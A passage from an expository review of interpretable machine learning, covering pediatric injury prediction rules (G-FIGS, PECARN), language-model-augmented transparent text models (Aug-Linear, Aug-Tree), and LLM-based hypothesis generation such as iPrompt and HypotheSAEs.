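$$\sum_{i \in t} w_i\,(r_i - \bar r_t)^2, \qquad w_i = P(\text{under 2} \mid x_i)$$

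where $r_i$ is a child's residual and $\bar r_t$ is the weighted average residual in the group. A three-year-old who fell off a sofa resembles a baby in most respects and counts for a lot. A child who crashed a bicycle counts for very little. The model for older children uses the opposite probabilities.

The classifier is readable too. In the abdominal data, a bicycle injury multiplies the odds that a child is two or older by about 7.5. "Abdominal pain" and "no abdominal pain" both raise those odds, presumably because only a child who can talk can give either answer. Likewise, the final model for babies uses tenderness, which a doctor can check by touch, while the one for older children uses pain.

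Nasseri and colleagues tested G-FIGS on PECARN data for head injuries (42,428 children), neck injuries (3,313) and abdominal injuries (12,044). They limited each model to 16 splits, which is realistic because Tan and colleagues found that 93% of 643 popular tools on the medical website MDCalc stay within that limit. The table shows specificity at two required levels of sensitivity, averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

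| Method | Head, 92% | Head, 96% | Neck, 92% | Neck, 96% | Abdomen, 92% | Abdomen, 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 20.9 | 7.8 | 38.6 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| FIGS | 23.8 | 12.1 | 39.1 | 24.2 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| FIGS, one model per age group | 39.9 | 17.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| G-FIGS | 42.0 | 14.7 | 42.2 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 11.7 |

G-FIGS was best in four of the six columns and never far behind in the others. Sharing data helped most on the abdomen, where separate FIGS models did much worse than G-FIGS. In the last column, at a sensitivity of 96%, even the best model clears only about one uninjured child in nine. Each abdominal test set held about 41 children who needed treatment, so raising sensitivity from 92% to 96% means catching one or two more of them, and a couple of unusual children can greatly lower a model's score.

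The published rule seems to do much better than G-FIGS. At a sensitivity of 94% on Kornblith's test data, it cleared 41% of the children who needed no treatment, while G-FIGS cleared 18.8%. The comparison favors the published rule because its developers had seen the test children, but these results still give a hospital no reason to switch to G-FIGS. The G-FIGS abdominal model had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 50.8% on its own training data, so it lost most of its apparent specificity on new children.

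The two papers also report different results for FIGS. In the table, FIGS clears almost three times as many children as CART on the abdominal data at 92% sensitivity. But Kornblith and colleagues, using the same 12,044 records, found that FIGS learned "precisely the same rules as CART" and left it out of their comparison. The papers differed in how they prepared and divided the data and chose the models' settings. PCS is meant to guard against gains that disappear under another reasonable set of choices. The evidence for FIGS is stronger on the neck data, where it outperformed CART at every level of sensitivity.

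A sum of trees can help a reader by putting different topics in separate trees. In the neck model for babies, one tree covers signs and symptoms, another covers the type of accident and how the child reached hospital, and a third covers the overall severity of the injuries. When Tan and colleagues swapped up to 5% of the outcome labels at random, the refitted models used similar inputs. Both papers say the models need external validation before anyone uses them.

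### Testing the rules on new patients

Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024) carried out that validation for the PECARN rules in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*. They enrolled injured children at six emergency departments in California and Texas from December 2016 to September 2021. Doctors recorded the signs before they saw any scan results. The doctors chose which children to scan, because the researchers considered it unethical to require scans. To find injuries in children who had gone home, the team contacted families by phone or text message and searched medical records.

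The researchers had set two thresholds in advance. Each rule needed a sensitivity of at least 95%, and the researchers had to be confident that at least 99.5% of the children it cleared had no serious injury. The second threshold is easier to meet than it sounds, because only about 2% of the children in the abdominal group needed treatment.

| Rule | Children | Serious injuries caught | Children cleared | Specificity |
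|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 7,542 | 145 of 145 | 3,488 | 47% |
| Head, under 2 | 5,647 | 42 of 42 | 2,940 | 52% |
| Head, 2 and over | 14,352 | 168 of 170 | 6,017 | 42% |

The specificities can be calculated from the group sizes in *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary by NICHD, which funded the study. The two older children the head rule missed stayed in hospital for observation and did not need surgery.

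This is a strong result for rules short enough to fit on a card. Prediction models usually perform worse on new patients, but the abdominal rule performed slightly better than it had in 2013. The head rule for older children kept its sensitivity but cleared a smaller share of them than the 58% it cleared in 2009. Zero misses among 3,488 cleared children is still compatible with a true risk of about 1 in 1,000. Holmes and Kuppermann, who led the study, had also created the rules, but the fixed pass marks gave them little room to make their own work look better.

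Holmes said in UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024) that the rules "should now be widely disseminated and implemented into clinical practice". But the study measured how accurately the rules sort children. It did not compare hospitals that used them with hospitals that didn't, so it could not show how many scans the rules prevent. Ugalde and colleagues had listed that as a question for later studies.

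### What to do with one positive sign

The rules are much better for identifying who can skip a scan than who needs one. The SGEM's *Light Em Up Up Up* (2025), an emergency medicine podcast episode, reports a later analysis of children in the abdominal group with only one or two of the seven signs. Of the 1,639 children with one sign, 21 (1.3%) needed treatment, as did 27 (2%) of the 1,347 with two. Doctors had scanned 41% of these children. By subtraction from the full study, about 1,070 children had three or more signs, and 97 of them (about 9%) needed treatment.

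The risk rises with the number of signs, but the rule gives the same answer for one sign as for five. The risk also depends on the kind of sign, and was highest for a low coma score. In *Robust data validate PECARN rules*, Holmes says that a single sign "does not necessarily mandate" a scan. Doctors can act on this advice because they can see which sign triggered the rule.

*Multicenter external validation of the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network rule* (2025) examined whether the abdominal rule can exclude every injury, not just those that need treatment. It recommends adding blood tests and a chest x-ray for that purpose. Belfer, a clinician who reviewed the study, finds the rule helpful but would not hurry to send home a child with worrying blood results.

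Tests outside the United States are less convincing. *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging* (Tsang, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested the abdominal rule on old records at a Hong Kong hospital. The rule caught every serious injury, but there were only 13, and the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. The reported specificity of 97.2% is implausibly high. Tsang and colleagues suspect that doctors left minor signs out of the records, which made many children look as if they had none. They also cite a Japanese study from 2026 with a sensitivity of 100% and a more plausible specificity of 65.1%.

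### Do the rules reduce scanning?

There is some evidence that the head rules reduce scanning. A review cited in *Evaluating clinical characteristics and neuroimaging indications of paediatric traumatic brain injury patients* (2026) found that head scans fell by a median of 27% where hospitals used the PECARN rule. The effect must depend on how many children a hospital was scanning before. One centre in Singapore already scans fewer than 2% of children with head injuries. The PECARN head rules flag about half of such children, so a hospital like that could end up scanning more if its doctors ordered a scan for every flagged child.

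Lee and colleagues calculated that strict use of the neck rule would have cut the share of children who had CT scans from 17.2% to 6.9%. They projected this from existing records, and doctors do not follow rules strictly in practice. In the Hong Kong study, 22 of the 420 children whom the abdominal rule would have cleared had an abdominal scan anyway.

Doctors have been slower to adopt the abdominal rule, which is easy to read but still not in general use. Wiltjer (2025), in *Pediatric Abdominal Trauma*, wrote that few doctors used it by itself, although it may have shaped local hospital protocols. Alsabri, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Computed tomography in pediatric blunt abdominal trauma*, described the head rules as widely used but found no agreed approach to abdominal injuries. Holmes says that community hospitals are slow to adopt such rules partly because their doctors seldom see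 injured children.

A randomised trial could measure the effect on scanning directly. *Abdominal ultrasound (FAST) in hemodynamically stable children with blunt abdominal trauma* describes such a trial of a different tool. The trial will assign at least 3,194 children to usual care with or without an ultrasound, then compare how many have a CT scan and how many injuries doctors miss or find late.

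### No black box has taken the same test

The abdominal rule still flags more than half of the children who need no treatment. The PECARN studies don't show whether a black box would have spared some of them a scan. Holmes and colleagues did not compare the rules with one. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately excluded opaque models, and they concede that less readable models might have been more accurate. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes neural networks, random forests and similar methods that researchers have tried on children's head injuries, but none appears to have been compared with the PECARN rules in a prospective study of this size.

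The 2024 study shows that a rule short enough to memorise can be safe on thousands of new patients. A black box for the same decision would have little room to improve on the rule's sensitivity, so the case for one would have to rest on sparing more children a scan without missing more injuries.

A black box would also need more information than the rule uses. Seven yes-or-no signs allow only 128 combinations, so the output of any model of those signs, however complicated, fits in a table of 128 rows. The PECARN rule clears one row, the child with no signs. A better model of the same signs could clear a few more rows, such as vomiting alone, and would still be readable. An opaque model could offer something different only by using further inputs, such as age, heart rate or blood tests, which doctors would also have to collect.

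The latest alternative to the PECARN rule is also transparent. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI agent to build a head-injury model of five yes-or-no questions. On past patients' notes, the model reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the PECARN rule. It has not yet been tested on new patients.

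## Language models used only while fitting (2022–2023)

The PECARN rules start from signs that a doctor has already picked out, but text comes with no such list. The usual inputs to a transparent model of film reviews are every word, every pair of consecutive words (a bigram) and every run of three (a trigram). The longer runs matter because "not good" means something different from "not" and "good" taken separately.

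There are too many of these n-grams to learn from, even counting only the ones that occur in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion trigrams.

| Dataset | Training texts | Different trigrams | Share that occur once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank, news sentences | 2,313 | 39,597 | 91% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 8,530 | 147,426 | 93% |
| SST2, film reviews | 67,349 | 108,800 | 13% |
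| Emotion, tweets | 16,000 | 201,404 | 89% |

On three of the four datasets, a model with a separate weight for each trigram has to estimate about nine in ten of those weights from a single example. The share is lower on SST2 because its training texts include many overlapping pieces of the same sentences. A trigram that is not in the training texts has no weight.

A language model can supply some of the missing knowledge, because its embeddings of "not very amusing" and "not very funny" are similar. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) uses this knowledge only while fitting a transparent model, called an Aug-imodel (augmented interpretable model). Singh had also worked on FIGS, and coauthor Caruana had worked on the pneumonia model.

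The work first appeared in 2022, and *Nature Communications* published it in November 2023. The journal version renames the additive method from Aug-GAM to Aug-Linear, a more fitting name because the method gives each phrase one fixed weight instead of a curve. The main accuracy figures are the same in both versions.

### From embeddings to a dictionary

Aug-Linear gets its embeddings from BERT, a language model with about 110 million adjustable numbers that Google released in 2018. The fitting has four steps:

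1. Cut each training text into n-grams, using cross-validation to choose their maximum length.
2. Feed each n-gram to BERT by itself and average the output into one embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the n-grams in a text.
4. Fit a linear model to these sums, with a ridge penalty.

The fitted model is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta + w^T \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w^T \phi(x_i)$$

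where $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of the n-gram $x_i$ and $w$ is a list of 768 weights that all the n-grams share. The second form only rearranges the first, but it makes the model readable. Each product $w^T\phi(x_i)$ is a single number, so an analyst can calculate it once for every n-gram in the training data and store the results in a dictionary. After that, a prediction only requires looking up coefficients and adding them.

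For a yes-or-no outcome, the linear model learns 768 weights, whether the texts contain 7,000 n-grams or 200,000. Phrases with similar embeddings get similar coefficients, even if one of them occurs only once.

In an invented example, a review consists of the words "not good". Embeddings here have two numbers instead of 768, the weights are 2 and −1, and a positive total means a favourable review.

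| N-gram | Embedding | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.2 − 0.6 | −0.4 |
| good | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.4 − 0.2 | +1.2 |
| not good | (0.1, 1.6) | 0.2 − 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | (0.9, 2.4) | 1.8 − 2.4 | −0.6 |

Adding the coefficients gives the same −0.6 as applying the weights to the summed embedding. With a baseline of zero, a score of −0.6 corresponds to a 35% chance that the review is favourable.

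If the reviewer writes "honestly not good", the model adds coefficients for "honestly" and "honestly not", and the three in the table stay the same. If BERT embedded the whole review at once, the extra word could change all the numbers, because BERT adjusts its representation of each word to the words around it. It would then be impossible to tell how much of the total came from "not good". However, embedding n-grams separately makes the model miss interactions between words too far apart to share an n-gram.

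Singh and colleagues compared the coefficients of an SST2 model with people's ratings of the same phrases. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.63 for single words and bigrams, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary bigram model. They then used the fitted weights to score trigrams, which the linear model had not used in training. The correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary model fitted directly to trigrams.

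These trigrams were less new than they sound, because the version of BERT that embedded them had already had extra training on labelled reviews from the same dataset. Scoring a new phrase also means running BERT again. Singh and colleagues treat this step as optional, but predicting without a language model means either giving new phrases a coefficient of zero or scoring a long list of likely phrases in advance.

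### Adding similar phrases to a split

The tree version, Aug-Tree, starts with the phrase that CART picks and tries adding similar phrases from GPT-3 one at a time. A text matches the split if it contains the original phrase or any added one.

| Phrases in the split | Reviews that match | Negative among them | Impurity decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 8 | 8 | 2.17 |
| not good, awful | 14 | 14 | 4.07 |
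| not good, awful, poor | 20 | 15 | 1.56 |

The method keeps "awful" but drops "poor", because five of the six extra reviews that "poor" matches are favourable. Those reviews may be describing a poor family. The method thus uses the training labels to correct GPT-3 when a suggested phrase means something else in these texts.

GPT-3 returned about 83 different phrases per split on average, and Singh and colleagues report that an average of only 0.8 survived screening. The published rule removes a phrase only if it makes the split worse, so phrases that never occur in the training texts should survive. Since so few phrases survived, the program probably removes these too. If it does, Aug-Tree cannot learn about phrases missing from the training data, although Singh and colleagues list the ability to do so among its benefits.

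The phrases that remain are mostly sensible. For financial news, the additions to "fell" included "slipped", "slumped", "plunged" and "lost ground", while those to "increased" included "widened" and, less obviously, "consolidated". Three doctoral students rated how well the additions matched the original phrase, and the average for each dataset was between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for randomly paired phrases.

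Aug-Tree had a higher AUC than CART on all four datasets. The gain was largest on the tweets (0.574 to 0.680) and smallest on Rotten Tomatoes (0.599 to 0.622). A single Aug-Tree is still a weak model. It classified 61% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 57% of SST2 reviews correctly, when guessing would get about half right. A tree is much shorter than a dictionary of coefficients, but most reviews probably contain few of the phrases the tree tests for.

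### Accuracy on four datasets

The additive version did much better. The table shows the percentage of texts that each method classified correctly. Fine-tuning means training a language model further on labelled examples of one task.

| Method | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| Aug-Linear, BERT without fine-tuning | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 | 78.0 |
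| Aug-Linear, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT itself | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |

On financial news, Aug-Linear made half as many errors as plain n-grams, but more than three times as many as BERT. On the tweets, it did barely better than plain n-grams.

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. With BERT as Google released it, Aug-Linear beat plain n-grams only on Rotten Tomatoes and was 22 points worse on the tweets. In practice, the method takes a black box already trained for the task and compresses part of its knowledge into a dictionary. It fits the dictionary's weights to the true labels instead of BERT's outputs, so the dictionary is not quite a surrogate. The choice of black box also matters. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave better results on both sets of film reviews (83.6% and 89.1%) but only 77.8% on financial news.

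The financial figures are the least reliable. For the Financial PhraseBank, Singh and colleagues used FinancialBERT, a public model that its developer had apparently fine-tuned on the same dataset. Unless the developer held out the same 1,140 sentences that Singh and colleagues tested on, some test sentences were already in the model's training data, which would inflate both the 92.8% and the 98.0%. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, warn that such overlap partly explains the near-perfect scores of two other finance models on this dataset. For the same reason, *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) treats a similar model as a benchmark instead of a competitor.

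A mixed system recovers most of the lost accuracy. It uses Aug-Linear when the predicted probability of the top class is above a threshold and passes the remaining texts to BERT. When each model handled half the texts, average accuracy was about half a percentage point below BERT's. This works because Aug-Linear's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. But the hard cases, where people are most likely to want reasons, go to BERT, which is a black box.

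### Newer language models on the same task

In 2022, Aug-Linear could beat language models thousands of times its size. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, averaged 40.9% across the four datasets without any training examples, and GPT-3 averaged 64.5%. On financial news, which has three classes, they scored 27.0% and 39.6%, where random guessing would score 33%.

These comparisons are now out of date. Singh and colleagues used 3,453 financial sentences, the same number that *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) gives for the subset on which at least 75% of the annotators agreed. *FinSentLLM* (2025) tested newer models on that subset, and GPT-4o mini classified 91.2% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5 88.4%. Bisharat and Hean used only the sentences with unanimous labels, which are easier. In their test, simple word lists scored between 54% and 64%, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored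 92.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6%.

In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) compared all three kinds of model on the same sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. The best n-gram model reached 0.766 and the best fine-tuned relative of BERT reached 0.877. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.896 without training examples, but its lead over the fine-tuned model could be due to chance. On a finer five-point scale, its lead was clear, at 0.838 against no more than 0.734.

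Other recent tests are less favourable to general models. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that the leading systems without task-specific training scored about one point below fine-tuned models, a difference too small for the test to show which were better. Model size also still matters. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 22 datasets, including three of the four that Singh and colleagues used, and the best averaged a macro-F1 of 0.67.

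Someone who wants only accurate labels can therefore often get them from a general language model without collecting any training data. The dictionary still takes far less compute to run, and people can inspect it. It is roughly a thousand times smaller than BERT, which is small by current standards, and it needs no special hardware.

### Can anyone read 250,000 coefficients?

Singh and colleagues describe Aug-Linear as completely transparent. A Rotten Tomatoes dictionary has 257,978 entries when it includes single words, bigrams and trigrams, and reading one entry per second without a break would take three days. The dictionary fails Lipton's test of simulatability because nobody could keep all of it in mind, but it passes his weaker test of decomposability because each entry makes sense by itself.

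A single prediction is easier to check, because a review of 20 words contains 57 of these n-grams and a patient reader could add up their coefficients. It is harder to say what one word contributed. A word in the middle of the review belongs to six n-grams: itself, two bigrams and three trigrams. To work out the prediction without that word, a reader has to subtract six coefficients and add three for the new n-grams formed when its neighbours become adjacent. Lage and colleagues found that people were slow at this kind of question even with short rule sets.

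Pruning helps somewhat. Deleting the smaller half of the coefficients made Singh and colleagues' models for financial news and tweets more accurate when the models were fitted with sequences of up to four words. Dropping every trigram that occurs only once would still leave about 120,000 entries for Rotten Tomatoes.

The coefficients also come from a black box, but this makes no difference when tracing a prediction, because the dictionary is the whole model. Anyone who changes an entry can work out exactly which outputs will change. By contrast, SHAP or LIME applied to BERT would give the same word different scores in different texts.

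The origin of a coefficient matters more when someone needs to check or repair the model. When the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve looked odd, Caruana and colleagues could go back to the patients' records and find out why. But the coefficient of a phrase that occurs once depends mostly on how BERT represents similar phrases, and there are few records to consult. Suppose BERT's embeddings link the word for some nationality with bad news. Every n-gram containing that word could then have a slightly negative coefficient, and deleting the word's own entry would leave the others in place. An auditor could find them all with a text search, which is impossible in BERT, but would first have to suspect that word.

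*Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) argues that an interpretable predictor needs both a readable model and readable inputs. Aug-Linear meets this standard when it predicts from its dictionary, because the inputs are phrases, but not during fitting, when the inputs are 768 unnamed numbers. That seems acceptable for sorting film reviews. In medicine, an auditor would want to know which coefficients are based on many patients and which mainly on BERT, and the dictionary does not record this.

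### Phrases that activate parts of the brain

Brain researchers sometimes fit a model only to read its coefficients. Singh and colleagues used recordings of one person's brain activity during hours of listening to spoken stories. The scanner divided the brain into 95,556 small regions called voxels. For each voxel, a model predicted activity from the 20 words before each time point, skipping the latest four because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity.

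Aug-Linear predicted better than BERT on average. For the best-predicted voxel, its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the measured activity, and the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as "are you sure" and "wow I never". In the Aug-Tree models, two voxels seemed to respond when "says" occurred together with "me" or "you", a combination that an n-gram can't capture if the words are far apart. These interpretations are hypotheses based on one listener's data. Singh and colleagues suggest testing such findings with new scans that use phrases chosen to activate a particular region.

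### Later models built on words and phrases

An older use of n-grams is to predict the next word from what followed the same few words in earlier text. Current language models do something similar with circuits called induction heads, which search the text so far for an earlier match to the latest words and copy what came next. If a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, the induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely prediction.

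An induction-head n-gram model uses this mechanism transparently. It finds earlier passages that match the current one and predicts from the words that followed them, so a reader can see where a prediction came from. Exact matches for long passages are rare, a problem trigram models also have. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction head can also give weight to partial matches, much as older n-gram models used smoothing to allow for unseen phrases. A transparent version would need its own measure of similarity between passages. If a neural network computes that measure, the reader can see the matching passages but not why they count as similar.

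Induction heads can also improve a black box without making it readable. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) added n-gram versions of these heads to neural language models. This reduced perplexity by 6.7% in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word.

*Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses BERT to add keywords to the input of a Tsetlin machine, which classifies texts with rules about which words they contain. The method sorts news articles into 200 groups using their BERT embeddings, and the machine learns typical keywords for each group, such as "basketball", "olympic" and "team". The method then adds these keywords to the word list of every article in the group and fits the final rules. On a standard set of news articles, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 94.8%, close to the 95.7% of a large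 fine-tuned BERT.

The rules remain short, but BERT apparently has to assign each new article to a group before they can run, so it still takes part in every prediction. An article about a soccer match could also satisfy a rule that requires "basketball" and "olympic" without containing either word, so a reader who checked the rule against the article would wrongly conclude that it did not apply.

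## Language models that state the pattern in a dataset (2022–2026)

An Aug-Linear dictionary can have 250,000 coefficients, and readers have to work out from them what separates good reviews from bad ones. A language model can instead state the difference in a sentence, such as "negative reviews mention food poisoning". Anyone can read the sentence, and it covers an idea that people express in many different words. Because it is also easy to believe, checking it is more important than writing it.

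### Searching for a sentence that works as a prompt

Normally a person writes a prompt and a language model produces answers. Interpretable autoprompting, which Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) introduced in *iPrompt*, reverses this. It starts with inputs and their correct answers, such as "2 5" with 7 and "3 1" with 4, and searches for the prompt $s$ that makes the answers most probable. In essence, it maximises

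$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid s, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its answer and $P$ is the probability that the language model gives. The search uses GPT-J and goes like this:

1. Show GPT-J a few examples followed by an unfinished line, such as "To compute the output from the input,", and let it continue. It might propose "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order".
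2. Use each proposal as a prompt, without the examples, and calculate its score. Keep the best few, here "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order".
3. Cut these off at a random point, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and let GPT-J finish them again. This produces variants such as "Sum the numbers".
4. Repeat until the score stops improving.

The table shows how often the top-ranked sentence was correct on tasks with a known description. AutoPrompt is an older method that swaps individual words to raise the same score, without requiring the result to be readable.

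| Tasks | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Proposals without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 language tasks | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| 20 more language tasks | 28% | 8% | 1% |

A sentence counted as correct if it contained a suitable keyword, so "Create a function named 'sum" passed for addition. Without the repetition in step 4, a measure of how highly the search ranked the first correct sentence (1 means always first) fell from 0.557 to 0.075 on arithmetic. Leaving the examples in place during scoring was just as harmful, presumably because GPT-J could then infer the task from them whatever the prompt was. The method also can't describe a task the language model can't do.

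A prompt can score well without describing the pattern in the data. On financial news, GPT-J scored 27.0% with a prompt written by a person, far below Aug-Linear, and 79.3% with prompts from iPrompt. But one of the iPrompt prompts was "The result was due to:", which doesn't describe what makes news good or bad. AutoPrompt's prompts, which were strings of unrelated words, reached 74.0%.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on chemistry, using a language model trained on scientific text. When the model was given lists of compounds that were or weren't toxic to a biological target, the top sentence mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs. No sentence did so in control runs without data. The test shows only that the method can recover a pattern that was already known.

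### Describing how two sets of text differ

Researchers often have two collections of text and a question about them, such as how the side effects of drug A compare with those of drug B. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system that proposes sentences about such a pair and then tests them one text at a time. They define the validity of a sentence $h$ as

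$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where $T(h,x)$ is a reader's certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of text $x$. If 30% of the patients on drug A clearly mention paranoia and 10% of those on drug B do, the sentence "mentions feelings of paranoia" has a validity of 0.2.

The system works on half of the texts. GPT-3 receives the user's goal and samples from both collections, and proposes 60 sentences. A smaller model, Flan-T5, then judges whether each sentence is true of each text. The system drops a sentence if the difference in how often it is true of the two collections could easily be due to chance. People check the remaining sentences against the other half of the texts.

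Checking the proposals greatly improved results on 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, the two collections differed in the intended way and also in a more obvious but irrelevant way, such as one being in English and the other in French. When GPT-4 wrote the proposals, the system found the intended difference in 27% of cases, compared with 8% without the check and 15% without the user's goal.

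On 675 real problems, the system produced 3,296 sentences. Zhong and colleagues paid people to test 21 of them on the held-out texts, at a cost of about $1,500, and 13 passed. This is weak evidence about the other sentences, because the researchers had picked the 21 partly for being likely to pass. Flan-T5 also overestimated validity. It gave "mentions lack of legroom" a validity of 0.38 when comparing reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline with those of its parent, while people reading held-out reviews arrived at 0.16. It gave higher figures than people did for all five discoveries the paper describes in detail.

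### Finding the pattern first and naming it afterwards

A prompt has room for only a small sample of a large collection. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, therefore search all the texts with statistics and use a language model only to name what they find. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Turn every text into an embedding and train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each embedding from a handful of about a thousand features. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to match one recognisable idea.
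2. Fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Keep the features that remain, for example 20.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the description that best sorts another 200 texts.

The statistics select a feature, but people read its description, and the two may not match. Let $S$ be the absolute difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without some property. Movva and colleagues prove that

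$$S(\text{description}) \ge S(\text{feature}) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\text{feature off}], \Pr[\text{description false}])}$$

Recall is the share of texts that activate the feature that also fit the description, and precision is the share of texts that fit the description that also activate the feature. Suppose a feature makes a difference of 0.30, recall and precision are both 90%, and the feature and the description each apply to 10% of the texts. The description must then make a difference of at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.19.

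Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method produced 20 sentences per dataset. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 sentences from HypotheSAEs had a statistically significant link to the outcome after controlling for the other sentences, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other methods. HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on the speeches, while a method that relies on a language model throughout took nearly ten hours and cost $11.02.

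A pattern can be significant and still predict only weakly. Headlines that referred to being surprised or shocked attracted more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question attracted fewer. But no single sentence about headlines had an AUC above 0.58, and all 20 together reached only 0.69.

Other researchers have applied the approach to language models' answers. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok 4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5 does. Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several other uses, but Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these tools are well suited to discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

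### A sentence that predicts well but is false

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) ran HypotheSAEs on speeches from Congress for *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. One of the best predictors it found of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speakers who use this phrase come mainly from whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

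This can mislead. Suppose that speakers from either party use the phrase in 40% of their speeches when their party is in the majority and in 10% when it is in the minority.

| Sessions | Republican speeches with the phrase | Democratic speeches with the phrase | Republican share of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 380 of 950 | 95 of 950 | 80% |
| Democratic majority | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20% |
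| All | 385 of 1,000 | 115 of 1,000 | 77% |

"Republicans ask for unanimous consent more often" fits these records only because Republicans held the majority in most of the sessions. They gave 77% of the speeches with the phrase. The phrase appears in 38.5% of Republican speeches and 11.5% of Democratic ones, so the sentence has a validity of 0.385 − 0.115 = 0.27. Held-out speeches from the same records would give much the same result, because they would come from the same mix of sessions. If each party held the majority half the time, both would use the phrase in 25% of their speeches and the validity would be zero. "The majority party asks for unanimous consent more often" is true whichever party holds the majority.

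Testing on held-out data guards against patterns that arise by chance, but not against a sample that differs from the population the sentence describes. Here, without the 100 speeches in the second row, no method could distinguish the two sentences using the data alone.

A sentence is easier to test if it specifies the population it describes. The prompts in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) include instructions to state the population where applicable, along with the variables and the direction and size of the effect.

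Sengupta and colleagues' own system, ExperiGen, uses two language-model agents. One proposes hypotheses, and the other writes and runs statistical tests and reports the results. On the speeches, the first agent suggested that the session might matter, and the second ran a test that allowed for it. The effect disappeared, and in sessions with a Democratic majority it reversed. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. However, the testing agent is unreliable. On 20 hypotheses from published studies, the default model correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

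A large consumer brand also tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that web forms get more sign-ups if they are centred and have a soft shadow. It randomly showed visitors either its usual page or one with the new design, and got 3,400 sign-ups from the usual page and 15,100 from the new one. This is much better evidence of a causal effect than any correlation in text, but it concerns one hypothesis, and the new design combined the two changes, so either could be responsible.

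*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adapts the second step of HypotheSAEs to account for variables that the researcher names. One version compares texts only within groups and gives rare groups extra weight. In an artificial test with a rare group, its sentences scored 0.73 out of 1 for matching the intended differences, compared with 0.39 for ordinary selection. This version fails when an effect reverses between groups. A second version handles reversals but did no better than ordinary selection when the group was rare. The unanimous-consent case has both a rare group and a reversal.

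### When an agent runs the whole analysis

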